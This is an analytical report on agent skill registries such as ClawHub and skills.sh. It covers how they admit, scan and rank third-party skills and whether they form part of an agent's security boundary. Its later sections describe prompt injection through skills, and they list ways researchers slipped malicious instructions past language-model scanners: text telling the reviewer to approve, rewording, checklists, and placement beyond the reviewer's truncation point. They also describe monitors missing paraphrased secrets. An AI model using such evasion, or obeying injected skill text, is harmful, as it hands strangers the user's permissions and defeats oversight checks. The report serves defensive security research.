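# Agent Skill Registries and Marketplaces: Indexing, Ranking and Their Place in the Agent Security Boundary

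## Agent skills and the registries that distribute them

An agent skill is a folder of instructions, with optional scripts and reference files, that an AI agent loads when a task requires it. An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it open files, run commands and use online services over many steps. A skill gives the agent a procedure it would otherwise have to work out each time, such as how a particular company files its expenses. People often share the skills they write, and registries collect them. A registry, in the broad sense, is any service that lists third-party skills for search and installation, whether its owner calls it a marketplace, hub, directory or leaderboard.

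Two of the larger registries are ClawHub, which serves the open-source agent OpenClaw, and skills.sh, which the web-hosting company Vercel runs for users of many agents. Both distribute text written by strangers to agents that act on what they read. Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026) therefore argue in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* that a registry's ranking, metadata display and governance are part of the agent's security boundary, the line between parties that deserve different degrees of trust.

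### What a skill contains and how an agent loads it

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, designed the agent skill format. *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes a skill as a directory with one required file, SKILL.md. The file opens with front matter, a short block of labelled fields that must include a name and a description. The body follows, written in ordinary prose with headings and lists. The directory can also contain scripts, reference documents and templates.

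Suppose someone writes a harmless skill called calendar-helper. Its description might be "Finds free times and drafts invitations. Use when the user wants to schedule or move a meeting." The body gives the steps: look up each person's time zone, list the busy periods, propose a few slots, and ask before sending anything. A small script converts times between zones, and a separate file lists public holidays by country.

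The agent reads a skill in stages. When a session starts, it receives only the name and description of each installed skill, as part of its system prompt, the standing text that precedes the conversation. If the user then asks for an hour-long meeting with two colleagues next week, the agent can match the request to the description, open SKILL.md and load the whole body into its context, the text it can use while it works. It opens the list of holidays only if holidays are relevant to the dates. It can run the script without reading the code. Anthropic gives the example of a PDF skill that keeps its form-filling advice in a separate file, which Claude opens only when there is a form to fill in.

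Anthropic calls this progressive disclosure, and it is meant to save tokens. Tokens are the pieces of text a model reads, each about the size of a short word, and a model has room for a limited number. *agent skills format*, a summary of the specification, puts a skill's name and description at about 100 tokens and its body at under 5,000. By those figures, fifty installed skills use about 5,000 tokens at the start of a session, compared with up to 250,000 if the agent loaded every body. But the agent sees only the name and description when it decides whether a skill is relevant, so whoever wrote them influences that decision before the agent reads any of the procedure.

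The specification has only six fields. Names can run to 64 characters and descriptions to 1,024, according to specification.website's *Agent Skills discovery*, a guide to publishing skills. Public Agent Wiki's *Agent Skills specification (SKILL.md format, verbatim)* lists the other four: license, compatibility, metadata and allowed-tools. None of the six is a version number or a list of other software that the skill needs. In *Agent Skills*, the blogger Willison (2025) enjoyed how tiny the document was but found it "heavily under-specified", with a metadata field that can hold more or less whatever an agent's makers choose.

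### How a skill differs from a software package

Skill registries such as ClawHub and skills.sh look much like npm and PyPI, the main registries for JavaScript and Python packages, and share some of their risks. A skill can contain scripts, and attackers have already used skills to spread password-stealing software.

A skill differs from a software library in that its instructions are written in prose. A library exports functions, and a programmer writes code that calls them. Xiong and Zhang (2026) write in *After the Party* that a skill's instructions shape which actions the host agent selects and in what order. The text's effect therefore depends on how a language model interprets it. Vercel writes in *Building a self-driving skills.sh leaderboard* that "Skills are prompt injections by design." A prompt injection is text that an agent reads as data but that gets it to act on the text author's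 instructions, and a skill's user has asked the agent to do so.

A skill also brings no permissions of its own and works with whatever the agent already has. Even a badly written calendar-helper can do little damage in an agent that can only read one calendar. The same folder can do much more damage in an agent with a command line, a mailbox and stored passwords, because the agent can use all of them to follow any instruction in the body. Xiong and Zhang therefore distinguish between what a skill declares, what the host's policy allows and what happens when the agent runs it.

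The difference between skills and packages is limited here, because library code also normally runs with the rights of the program that calls it. But a developer can determine a good deal about code in advance. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compares skills with fixed workflows and with tools (single functions that an agent can call). It concludes that a developer can verify a workflow or a tool's schema before use, but can verify a skill only in part.

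Many skills mention powerful actions. Of the 64,324 ClawHub skills that Xiong and Zhang could analyse in June 2026, 58.08% contained text that pointed to shell commands, and 57.06% contained text that pointed to network access. Their detector matches patterns in the text, and one of its patterns for network access is a web address, so a calendar skill that links to a help page could well count. The figures measure how many skills mention these actions and don't show what an agent would do.

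Packages also usually have a manifest, a machine-readable list of the other packages they need, but skills have no standard equivalent. Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Skills Are Not Islands*, built a tool that recovers dependencies from a skill's front matter, prose and scripts, and ran it on 1.43 million public skills. They found dependencies on external services (22.25%), on software packages (15.48%) and on other skills (8.92%). A skill that reuses another skill also depends on that skill's packages. More than 70% of the npm and PyPI packages in their data were indirect dependencies of this kind, which someone reading only the first skill would not see. Names don't reliably identify skills either, because 58.73% of the skills did not have a unique one.

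### Hosts, indexes and curated lists

ClawHub is a host, meaning it stores the files. According to OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works*, each listing has an owner, one or more published versions, the files, a changelog, usage counts and a security status. Published versions are immutable, so any change requires a new one. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) compared several marketplaces and found version information only on ClawHub.

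skills.sh works as an index. The publisher keeps the files, usually in a public repository on GitHub, and skills.sh lists and ranks them. "It's a leaderboard, not a registry," Vercel insists. The label reflects a real difference in control, since Vercel does not own the place where the files live. As a description of function it is harder to accept. On another page, Vercel's *About skills.sh*, the company presents the site as an open directory that indexes every public skill installed through its command-line tool, shows audit results and excludes some skills altogether. That is most of what a registry does.

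A curated list is a selection from a larger collection. *Awesome OpenClaw Skills* counted 5,705 skills on ClawHub on 7 February 2026 and kept 3,009. Its compilers left out 1,177 as possible spam, 669 that dealt with cryptocurrency and finance, 492 with duplicate or similar names, and 396 that published security audits had identified as malicious. They add that inclusion does not guarantee safety.

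Anthropic has a stricter selection process for Claude. Developers submit plugins, bundles that can include skills, through a portal the company announced on 25 September 2026. Every version goes through automatic checks, and people review new listings, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic centraliza la publicación de plugins para Claude en un nuevo portal*.

Publishers can also distribute skills without a central registry. Under a draft convention led by the internet company Cloudflare, a publisher puts an index of its skills at a fixed address on its own website. The index includes a digest (a short fingerprint computed from the file) for each skill, so that an agent can detect changes. Adoption is at an early stage, according to specification.website.

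### The path of one skill

To list calendar-helper on ClawHub, its publisher logs in and runs a publish command, and ClawHub creates a version record. skills.sh has no submission step. The publisher puts the folder in a public repository, and skills.sh lists the skill once a user installs it with Vercel's tool and the tool reports the installation.

A registry's operator controls admission, the decision whether a skill may be listed and downloaded. ClawHub lets anyone publish, subject to upload gates, automated checks, user reports and moderation. On skills.sh, Vercel has Claude read a skill's files and classify it as safe or suspicious when the first installation report comes in, so the first user has installed the skill before Vercel reviews it.

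ClawHub's software indexes each skill by extracting the name, description and requirements from its front matter and making the listing searchable. When a user searches for "calendar", the example query in the quick-start guide of OpenClaw's *ClawHub*, the ranking code determines which listings appear and in what order. OpenClaw uses stars and downloads to improve ClawHub's ranking, while skills.sh orders its leaderboard by installations. Both operators write their own ranking rules, but publishers and users supply most of the data those rules use.

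The user may choose a skill from those results, or an agent the user has sent to find a suitable skill may choose one. A person can first check the source links, versions and scan status on ClawHub's web page.

The user or the agent then runs an install command. ClawHub's tool puts the folder in a skills directory on the user's machine and records the installed version in a lock file. The next OpenClaw session picks up the skill and adds calendar-helper's description to the text the agent sees at the start. Anthropic recommends thoroughly auditing any skill from a less trusted source before installing it. Vercel likewise leaves the final judgement to the user, stating in its *Documentation* that it "cannot guarantee the quality or security of every skill".

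To fix a bug in a skill on ClawHub, the publisher releases a new version and can point the label "latest" at it. When a user runs the update command, the tool compares a fingerprint of the local files with the published versions and, according to OpenClaw's documentation, prompts the user before overwriting files that match none of them. On skills.sh, the publisher edits the repository. Vercel's pipeline compares fingerprints each time an installation report arrives and reviews the skill again if the content has changed.

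On ClawHub, publishers can delete their skills, and moderators can hold, hide or block a release. The release may then disappear from public search and installation, though its owner can still see it. Vercel hides suspicious skills from rankings and search but leaves their pages reachable by direct link, with a warning. The files stay in the publisher's repository. Changing a listing does not affect copies that users have already installed, because those are folders on their own disks.

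### From one company's format to more than a million listings

Anthropic launched skills in Claude in October 2025 and published the format as an open standard on 18 December, so that the same folder could work in other companies' agents. Hacker News users were discussing Vercel's leaderboard by 21 January 2026, in the thread *Show HN*. Vercel later reported tracking over 45,000 unique skills since launch. By autumn, people could use skills in ChatGPT as well as Claude, as Tom's Guide's *Unlock ChatGPT and Claude's hidden potential with these 5 free skills* explains.

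OpenClaw went viral in the same months, and ClawHub grew with it. The registry had 5,705 skills in early February and reached 33,399 on 20 March and 65,175 on 22 June, by Xiong and Zhang's count. Of the listings visible in June, 26,229 date from March. Growth then slowed from a spring average of about 350 skills a day to a net gain of about 130 a day, which brought the total to 68,096 on 14 July.

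Saha and colleagues give rounded sizes for four registries as of May 2026. Two of them have newer counts, and the latest figure for skills.sh comes from the counter on Vercel's *The Agent Skills Directory*.

| Registry | May 2026 | Newest count |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | 64,000 | 68,096 (14 July 2026) |
| skills.sh | 91,000 | 1,522,971 (23 September 2026) |
| SkillsDirectory | 36,000 | none found |
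| LobeHub | 288,000 | none found |

The skills.sh figure rose nearly seventeenfold in four months, but a change in what Vercel counts may account for as much of the rise as new skills do. The directory does not explain the increase. Registries that select what they list are far smaller. Anthropic's Claude Marketplace, where developers can also offer skills, opened in September 2026 with a little over 2,000 plug-ins and software interfaces, according to etailment's *Anthropic startet Claude Marketplace mit über 2.000 Plug-ins* (2026).

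Adding the rows together would also be a mistake, because indexes can draw on the same public repositories and the total could count the same skill more than once. OpenClaw also lets third-party catalogues reuse ClawHub's listings if they link back. For example, the programming teacher Matt Pocock keeps a collection of 27 skills on GitHub. JDN's *5 skills gratuites pour rendre votre agent de code plus fiable* gives one command that installs the collection from Anthropic's official plugin marketplace and others that install it in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, directly from the repository. Several of the same skills are also near the top of skills.sh.

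## What it means to call a registry part of the security boundary

Saha and colleagues argue that registries are part of the security boundary because they influence which skills users and agents install. They do not define "security boundary", a term that security engineers use in both a loose and a strict sense. The claim is fairly easy to defend in the loose sense, but most of it fails in the strict one. The part that holds still matters to anyone who runs an agent with broad permissions.

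### Boundary, attack surface and trusted component

Microsoft uses the term "security boundary" to decide which reported flaws in Windows it will fix with a security update. Its *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows* defines a security boundary as a logical separation between the code and data of domains with different levels of trust. The usual example is the boundary around the kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft states a goal for each boundary, so a researcher can tell whether an attack has broken it. The goal for the kernel boundary is that an ordinary program cannot access or tamper with the kernel's code and data.

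Microsoft counts a component as a security boundary only if the company has named it as one. It gives some familiar protections a lower status, such as User Account Control, the prompt that appears before a program makes system-wide changes. Microsoft calls this a "defense-in-depth" feature. It makes attacks harder, but its design has known limits, and Microsoft does not promise to fix every way around it.

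Shostack + Friends Blog's *Why do we call them trust boundaries?* quotes a stricter definition from the Microsoft engineer Mark Russinovich, who describes a security boundary as a wall that code and data cannot pass through "without the authorization of a security policy". Under this definition, a security boundary is a special kind of trust boundary, the looser term for any line between parties that deserve different degrees of trust.

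A system's security boundary differs from its attack surface. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines an *attack surface* as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. In a house, the walls and locks form the boundary, and every door and window is attack surface, whether or not it is locked.

A component is trusted, regardless of its quality, if its failure would defeat the system's protection. Engineers call all such components together the trusted computing base. Microsoft includes Windows administrators in it because they can turn off security features, so it draws no security boundary between administrators and the kernel.

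A registry can fit all three descriptions at once. The fields publishers fill in are attack surface. The registry is a trusted component for a user who installs the first result without reading it. A check that refuses hostile uploads comes closest to a boundary, and OpenClaw's developers already treat it as one. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, a community-maintained draft, shows ClawHub as the last of five trust boundaries. The controls it lists for ClawHub are publishing requirements, automated scans and a minimum age of 14 days for the publisher's GitHub account. These all concern admission rather than search ranking, so the disagreement is mostly about ranking and display.

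### The argument as premises

Saha and colleagues do not lay out their reasoning step by step, but it can take this form:

Premise 1: An installed skill can steer an agent that holds the user's permissions.

Premise 2: A registry influences which skill a user or agent installs.

Premise 3: Hostile publishers can influence what the registry shows.

Premise 4: Later checks do not reliably stop the harm.

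Conclusion: The registry's ranking, display and governance are part of the security boundary of the agents that install from it.

A skill can steer an agent largely because of how the skill format is designed. The user approves a skill based on the actions it declares, but unless the host program restricts it, the skill can use every action available to the agent, in that session and all later ones. For example, calendar-helper might declare that it reads the calendar and drafts invitations, while the agent can also run commands and read every file the user can read. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between the available and declared actions the consent gap. In December 2025, researchers at Cato CTRL demonstrated it with a supposed image converter whose script downloaded and ran ransomware. How often an agent obeys a hostile instruction varies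 between models and has to be measured by experiment.

The registry's influence on installation also follows partly from logic. If a search returns ten calendar skills out of a hundred, it affects which ones the user will consider. Estimating the size of this effect requires evidence that the experiments by Saha and colleagues do not provide. They measured how far a skill rises in a ranking and which of two skills an agent picks when it sees both, but not how many extra installations a higher position brings.

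The premise about hostile publishers is entirely empirical and has the most direct support. Saha and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls the text of one skill but has no access to the registry's software, other people's skills, the model or users' queries. This attacker could raise the skill's position in a ranking modelled on ClawHub's by adding a short text to it. Attackers have also inflated download counts.

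The agent's set-up determines whether later checks stop the harm. In *Agent Skill Security*, Badhe and Tiwari (2026) treat each stage of a skill's life as a separate trust boundary. In their run-time experiment, every attack succeeded when nothing monitored the agent, and 23% still succeeded when a monitor checked each tool call and tracked sensitive data between steps. The monitor tracked data by matching text strings, so it lost track when the model paraphrased a secret before sending it on. They conclude that later stages cannot reliably make up for a missing earlier one. That is a reasonable inference from the attacks the monitor missed, but they tested each stage separately, as Saha and colleagues did, and neither team measured how many attacks would get past all the stages in sequence.

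Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion depends on a fifth: anything that influences which untrusted material gains the user's permissions is part of the boundary around those permissions. This is a proposal about how to use the word "boundary", so no experiment can settle it. It is also too broad, because a friend's recommendation or an advertisement can lead someone to install a skill, and few engineers would call either one part of the agent's security boundary. A registry differs from both because it is a permanent channel that software can query, and its operator can refuse, hide or reorder what passes through it. That makes it a sensible place for controls, but doesn't show that those controls exist.

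### Four test cases

If every agent ran in a perfect sandbox, an enclosure from which programs can reach nothing outside, the registry would be irrelevant to the safety of whatever stayed outside but would still matter for whatever the user let in. A hostile skill could not steal passwords kept outside the sandbox, however highly the registry ranked it. The sandbox is a later check that stops this harm, so the argument fails in this case. But a calendar skill needs access to a calendar, and probably permission to send invitations, and a hostile one could misuse both without breaking out of the sandbox. It could also give wrong answers.

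Sandboxing varies by host. Li and colleagues point out that the same SKILL.md runs in isolation on Anthropic's Claude API but with the user's full local rights in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, unless the user turns on its isolation modes. The registry can therefore be critical to one user's security and nearly irrelevant to another's, even when both install the same skill.

If a registry lists matching skills in random order, better wording can no longer lift a hostile skill above its rivals. With twenty honest calendar skills and one hostile one, the hostile skill comes first in one search out of 21. But if its publisher uploads 19 more copies, half of the forty listings are hostile, and one of them comes first half the time. Random order therefore prevents one kind of manipulation but leaves the registry relying entirely on admission checks to keep hostile skills out. It also prevents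 the operator from ranking doubtful skills lower.

A company allow-list reduces the registry's influence further. Suppose a company's security staff approve thirty skills, record a fingerprint of each, and configure the agents to refuse everything else. The company now controls which skills its agents accept, and staff use the registry only to find candidates, though it can still mislead them about which skills deserve a review. The registry regains much of its influence if the list contains only names and the agents accept each new version automatically, because other people can then change the contents of an approved skill.

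Windows has two comparable features. Microsoft commits to fixing flaws in Windows Defender Application Control, which lets a device run only code that conforms to its policy. AppLocker also blocks unauthorised applications, but Microsoft classes it as defence in depth. Even for Application Control, Microsoft excludes attacks that work through an application the policy permits. An approved skill can create the same kind of gap if it tells the agent to fetch further instructions from a website, because the website can change without changing the skill's fingerprint.

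In the fourth case, a user installs a skill directly from a repository address. No registry ranks, displays or approves the skill, but it can do just as much damage. Li and colleagues describe a demonstration from June 2026 in which researchers at Air Security got a malicious skill merged into an open-source community repository, advertised it on Instagram and gained control of more than 26,000 agents. So a large-scale attack does not require a registry, and a user who protects only the route through the registry leaves another open. The case is less clear for skills.sh, where every skill comes from a publisher's repository. Someone who finds an address on the leaderboard and installs from it is still fully subject to the registry's influence.

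### Three objections

One can accept all four premises and still object that ranking enforces no policy, because a skill ranked 400th is as easy to install by name as one ranked first. By Russinovich's definition, the ranking is exposure, or attack surface in NIST's terms, and calling it a boundary suggests a protection that does not exist.

This objection succeeds for ordinary ranking, because relevance and popularity are not judgements about what a skill may do. It is weaker against governance, because ClawHub's moderators can refuse passage by blocking a release. Ranking and governance also overlap when Vercel applies a safety rule by hiding suspicious skills from its rankings and search. Direct links are a known way around that rule, so it resembles the defence-in-depth features in Windows.

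A more practical objection is that the proper control is least privilege at run time, meaning each program should have only the permissions its task requires. If calendar-helper can access only one calendar, the user needn't worry much about how it reached the top of a list. Run-time limits also protect people who install from a repository address or an advertisement, which no improvement to a registry can do. OpenClaw's own threat model gives sandboxed execution of skills its highest priority.

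The recommendation is needed because no run-time sandbox separates an installed skill from the agent's own privileges, which the same document lists as a known gap. OpenClaw can run an agent's tools in a container, but a skill inside it still has the same access as the agent. Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, likewise finds no enforceable trust boundary between third-party skills and high-privilege tools in *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis*.

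Least privilege is also hard to apply to skills because the format does not require authors to state what access a skill needs. An author can list permitted tools in the optional allowed-tools field, but the specification does not require hosts to enforce the list. According to Li and colleagues, Claude Code applies the field, but Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, does not read it. They add that strict isolation is incompatible with skills that legitimately work on arbitrary files across a project. Even with exactly the right permissions, a mail skill can still send the wrong message. The objection is right about priorities, since run-time limits apply however a skill arrived, but the registry still matters while those limits are missing or have to be loose. Saha and colleagues ask for both least privilege and better registries.

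The remaining objection is that, given Vercel's disclaimer about quality and security, it seems odd to say that an open index has failed to defend a boundary its operator never offered to defend. Microsoft's practice supports this objection, because Microsoft treats a component as a security boundary only once it has named it as one.

A disclaimer settles what the operator owes, but users may still depend on the service. The post on Shostack + Friends Blog rejects the idea that a boundary exists only when a company commits to defending it. It favors companies defining their boundaries, committing to them and publicly abandoning the ones that don't hold. By that standard, Vercel's disclaimer is useful information, and it makes sense for users to put a control somewhere else. OpenClaw is in a different position because it drew ClawHub as a trust boundary in its own documentation.

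### What survives the strict definition

Under the strict definition, ranking and metadata display are not part of the security boundary. Admission can be part of it if the operator states a policy and blocks skills that violate it, even if the check misses some. Ranking and metadata display still matter to security in a weaker sense, because users depend on the registry and its attack surface is open to any publisher. If nothing confines a skill after installation, manipulating the registry's results can be enough to compromise the user.

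Whether a registry is part of the security boundary depends mostly on whether anything confines a skill after it is installed. Microsoft explains that getting past a defence-in-depth feature poses no direct risk by itself, because the attacker must also break a real boundary or use another technique, such as social engineering. An agent with broad permissions and no sandbox has no such second barrier, since a hostile skill has the agent's permissions once someone installs it. The registry is then like a defence-in-depth feature with little other protection behind it.

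An operator who accepts this weaker claim would investigate a manipulated search result as a security incident, not only as spam. OpenClaw's vulnerability reporting rules exclude attacks that consist only of prompt injection and bypass no boundary. Under such rules, if neither manipulating the ranking nor getting an agent to obey a skill's text counts as bypassing a boundary, a researcher who combines the two may have a working attack that nobody has agreed to fix.

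### When an agent searches and installs

So far, a person has usually decided which of the search results to install. That person may be careless, but someone other than the publisher has still authorised the installation. An agent that can search for and install skills on its own removes this step. MITRE (2026), the US research organisation behind a widely used catalogue of attacks on AI systems, singles out OpenClaw because it can make decisions and act across a user's systems without continuous human oversight.

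When an agent rather than a person searches a registry, the results enter the same context as the agent's instructions, so a hostile publisher can influence the agent through a listing before it installs anything. Many agents that run the same model and send the same query may also make the same mistake, whereas a group of people would probably make different choices.

If an agent always installs the first result, the ranking code determines which stranger's instructions gain the user's permissions. This extreme case is the closest ranking comes to being a security boundary, but it still doesn't meet the strict definition, because a formula for relevance and popularity is not a security policy. A boundary belongs at this point, but nobody has built one.

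The agent's host can supply the missing authorisation by letting the agent search freely but refusing to install any skill that is not on an allow-list or that no person has approved. The host's own code has to enforce this, because a persuasive listing can lead the agent to ignore a rule that exists only in its prompt. Human approval at this point still leaves the consent gap. According to Li and colleagues, one approval covers everything the skill later tells the agent to do, including instructions its publisher adds afterwards.

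## How registries decide which skills to admit

Admission is the part of a registry's work that comes closest to a security boundary. Under open publication, anyone can submit a skill and the operator looks for reasons to refuse it, whereas a curated registry keeps a skill out until someone approves it. ClawHub and skills.sh are both open. Since early 2026 they have relied on automated checks to find harmful skills, but these checks often miss skills that are disguised in simple ways.

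### Open publication and curation

At first, ClawHub's only restriction on publishing was that the publisher's GitHub account had to be at least a week old, The Hacker News reported in February 2026. After attackers began posting malware, OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, added a way for users to report skills. By default, ClawHub hid any skill that more than three people had reported.

An account-age rule slows down attackers who need a new account after each ban. It doesn't restrict what they upload, and one qualifying account can publish many skills. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes one ClawHub user with 314 skills, all of which the company identified as malicious.

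The minimum age has probably risen since then. OpenClaw's threat model gives 14 days, and a user's guide on ClawHub lists an error message with the same figure. Another user's guide, ClawHub's *Skill Publish Guide*, still gives one week.

More importantly, ClawHub has changed when it checks skills. In February, it scanned skills after publishing them. According to OpenClaw's *Publishing*, it now marks each new release as pending, and nobody can find, install or download it until it passes the security checks. ClawHub does not publish a release if the checks detect something malicious, keep failing or take too long. A July version of *Publishing* stated only that new releases "may" stay out of the normal install and download pages until review finishes.

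ClawHub also checks that the publisher has the right to use the chosen owner name, and it accepts only certain file types, which exclude compiled programs and archives. Publishers cannot use "verified" or "trusted" as topic labels. OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* adds a content policy that prohibits, among other things, account takeover tools, deceptive payment schemes, obfuscated install commands and undeclared requirements for passwords or keys. This gives ClawHub the stated policy that the strict definition of a security boundary requires. Enforcing the policy takes judgement, because a program cannot easily determine whether a payment scheme is deceptive.

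Curators differ in how closely they examine skills. The compilers of *Awesome OpenClaw Skills* exclude skills on grounds such as subject or a name similar to another skill's, which they could check without reading the instructions. Anthropic has people review new plugin listings, but later versions may get only the automatic checks.

The security consultancy Trail of Bits argues for curation in *The sorry state of skill distribution* and maintains its own curated collection. It advises organisations to know where their skills come from, pin each skill to a specific version and control who can add or update one. This advice mostly concerns origin and control, and a curator could follow all of it without reading a skill closely. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, goes further and recommends that organisations verify the publisher's identity and audit a skill's files line by line.

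Knowing a skill's origin helps because its contents can be ambiguous. Anthropic's own skills for Office documents include a script that loads a compiled library into another program to get around a sandbox restriction. Trail of Bits finds it hard to imagine a skill doing anything more suspicious, though the purpose is most likely legitimate. The script includes an explanation, but an attacker could write the same one, so knowing that Anthropic wrote the script is better evidence than anything in the text.

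Curation can let malicious skills through. The maintainers of an open-source community repository merged the malicious skill that Air Security later advertised on Instagram. Curation is also slow. By June 2026, OpenClaw was running its checks on thousands of publishing events a day, far more than a small staff could audit line by line. Open registries can still curate part of what they offer. ClawHub also distributes plugins, and OpenClaw's *HTTP API* describes an official plugin channel that accepts releases only from trusted publishers.

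### ClawHub's automated checks

ClawHub's simplest check is a program that uses fixed rules to search a skill's files for risky patterns, such as commands that run with administrator rights, code that reads passwords and sends data over the network, or phrases typical of prompt injection. This check is fast and takes little compute, but it doesn't show whether a risky action makes sense for a particular skill. For example, a backup tool may need to read many files and send them somewhere.

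OpenClaw therefore also has a language model review the skill, in a step called ClawScan. According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, the main criterion is coherence, meaning that the skill's name, summary, requested access and contents should match what a user would expect. For example, a calendar skill may reasonably ask for access to a calendar, but not for the user's saved browser passwords. The model also receives any context the publisher has provided. Publishers can use this to explain unusual behaviour, but dishonest ones can also use it to mislead the model.

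In February 2026, OpenClaw added VirusTotal, a service that checks files against many antivirus engines, to ClawHub. ClawHub packs a skill's files into an archive so that identical contents always produce the same fingerprint, then looks up that fingerprint in VirusTotal's database. If the database has no analysis from Code Insight, VirusTotal's language-model tool, ClawHub uploads the whole archive. Code Insight, which uses Google's Gemini model, reads SKILL.md, then any scripts and resources it mentions, and summarises what the skill would do.

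Antivirus engines alone can miss malicious skills. VirusTotal examined a ClawHub skill called "Yahoo Finance" that no engine flagged, because the archive contained almost no code. Its instructions told users to download and run a program from elsewhere before using the skill, and that program was malware. Code Insight identified the skill as malicious from the instructions. But when OpenClaw announced the partnership, it warned that VirusTotal would not catch everything, and that a carefully written prompt injection would not appear in a database of known threats.

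The newest check is SkillSpector, a scanner from NVIDIA that ClawHub adopted in June 2026. It uses fixed rules and a language model to look for hidden instructions, excessive access and mismatches between a skill's stated purpose and its behaviour. Its findings alone do not block a skill.

In the pipeline OpenClaw described with SkillSpector, ClawScan runs last. It now receives the results from the fixed rules, VirusTotal and SkillSpector, along with the skill's origin and moderation history, and rates the skill clean, suspicious or malicious. OpenClaw justifies this design by pointing out that the three scanners rarely flag the same skills. Blocking every skill that any scanner flagged would also block many legitimate ones. ClawScan rated one skill suspicious rather than malicious even though SkillSpector had reported 173 findings.

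Leaving the verdict to one model is also risky, because a publisher could write text that misleads ClawScan into discounting a correct warning from another scanner.

### How skills.sh checks a skill

On skills.sh, the files stay in the publisher's repository, so Vercel reviews a copy. Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh* announced reports from three security companies, Gen, Socket and Snyk, covering more than 60,000 skills. Vercel puts each skill's reports on its page, and its installation tool shows the results and a risk level before it adds the skill.

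Vercel's own review by Claude differs from ClawScan's in that it checks whether a user could read the skill and understand what it will do. Claude accepts forceful language, network access and lessons in hacking, but flags encoded commands, unreadable code, unexplained downloads and skills that consist only of a link. Vercel's list of things to flag doesn't include clearly written harmful instructions, although Claude may flag them anyway. This criterion protects users who read skills before installing them, but does much less to protect an agent that installs them unattended.

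To test the review, Vercel's staff wrote a malicious skill with a hidden instruction to run a script that downloaded and executed other code. The review flagged it immediately, but this was a single test written by the people who designed the review. The pipeline reads only text files, and skills.sh does not restrict file types as ClawHub does, so a publisher can include compiled files that this review does not cover.

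### Which verdicts block a skill

A scanner may detect a harmful skill, but the operator's enforcement policy determines whether users can still install it. The two registries differ most in how they treat doubtful skills.

| Result of the checks | ClawHub | skills.sh |
|---|---|---|
| No serious concern | Listed and available to install | Listed and available to install |
| Suspicious | Available with a warning; searchers can choose to filter it out | Hidden from rankings and search; available by direct link with a warning |
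| Malicious | Refused, or blocked from download if already public | Hidden from rankings and search; available by direct link with a warning |
| Checks unfinished | Kept out of search, installation and download | The first installation comes before Vercel's review |

ClawHub is stricter than Vercel with malicious skills because it stores the files and can refuse to supply them. But its search includes suspicious skills unless a user or program filters them out, and Vercel's search is stricter about these. An agent that takes the first ClawHub result without that filter could therefore install a skill that ClawHub's own checks had marked as suspicious.

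OpenClaw said in February that it kept suspicious skills available "for transparency" and expected some false positives. ClawHub's *nvidia-nemoclaw* listing shows why a warning can be reasonable. VirusTotal and OpenClaw's reviewer both rated the skill suspicious. The reviewer noted that the skill's instructions require an NVIDIA key, while its registry metadata declares no credentials. The publisher may have concealed the requirement or carelessly omitted it.

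People can overrule the software's decision to admit or block a skill. Moderators can act on a user's report and, in severe cases, ban the publisher. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, severe findings can also put a publisher's whole account on hold, so that future uploads start out hidden. A publisher can appeal, or download the scan results for a blocked version, fix the problem and submit a new version.

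### An experiment with a copy of ClawHub's pipeline

To measure how many malicious skills get through, Saha and colleagues built a local copy of ClawHub's checks as they stood before SkillSpector. The copy ran fixed rules, then a language-model reviewer, then VirusTotal. It labeled a skill malicious if any of the three did, and clean only if all three found nothing.

They ran 100 popular ClawHub skills through the copy and kept the 47 that were in English and passed every check. For each skill, they had GPT-5 write two harmful one-sentence instructions that fitted its purpose, then reviewed the instructions by hand. For example, an instruction added to an email skill might tell the agent to treat messages from a particular sender as commands. This produced 94 malicious variants. Because the original skills had passed every check, any new warning could be attributed to the added text.

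The checks flagged every variant with a plainly worded instruction, rating 68.2% of them malicious and the rest suspicious. But a registry that blocks only skills rated malicious and allows suspicious ones with a warning would still have left about 32% of these undisguised attacks available to install.

Saha and colleagues then disguised the instructions in four ways, changing only the text of SKILL.md.

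| How they disguised the instruction | Share that escaped a malicious verdict |
|---|---|
| No disguise | about 32% |
| Added text telling the reviewing model to approve the skill | 36.5% |
| Reworded the instruction as routine business | 73.9% |
| Divided it into steps in a checklist for completing the task | 66.3% |
| Placed it beyond the part of the file the model reads | 100% |

Telling the model to approve the skill raised the escape rate by less than five percentage points. Rewording harmful steps worked much better, probably because they can look like ordinary automation once the wording no longer signals bad intent. For example, a travel skill may have good reasons to send someone's documents somewhere, so the reviewer has to judge whether the recipient is appropriate.

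The most effective disguise was to place an instruction far down a long file, because the reviewing model received only the beginning. The pipeline rated 87.1% of these skills clean and the rest only suspicious. With the checklist, 23.9% were rated clean, so most of the skills that escaped blocking would at least have carried a warning. A better model would still have missed the instruction placed further down, because it would have received the same partial file.

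The exact percentages deserve some caution because none of them corresponds to a whole number of skills out of 94. They would fit totals of 85 in some conditions and 92 in others, so some variants may have been left out of the counts, perhaps because a scan failed. The large differences would remain, but the gap between no disguise and text addressed to the reviewer could be only four skills.

The local copy also lacked the moderators, user reports and account holds that help protect a real registry, and it could not consider a publisher's record. Saha and colleagues checked its verdicts against ClawHub's moderation reports but acknowledge that the production system may behave differently. The copy's rule for combining results was in one respect stricter than the arrangement OpenClaw described in June, because a single malicious finding was enough for a malicious verdict. Saha and colleagues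 did not report running the disguised skills in an agent, so the percentages measure how often a skill would get past the checks, not how often it would do harm.

The test skills came from only five subject areas and from the most popular listings in each. But Saha and colleagues edited only SKILL.md, while a real attacker could also change scripts and other files, or keep trying until a version passed.

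### Tests of the live scanners

In June 2026, Trail of Bits published tests of the scanners that the registries used. Its staff wrote four malicious skills, spending less than an hour in total on three of them. They used these to get past ClawHub's detector, all three scanners on skills.sh and Cisco's open-source skill scanner.

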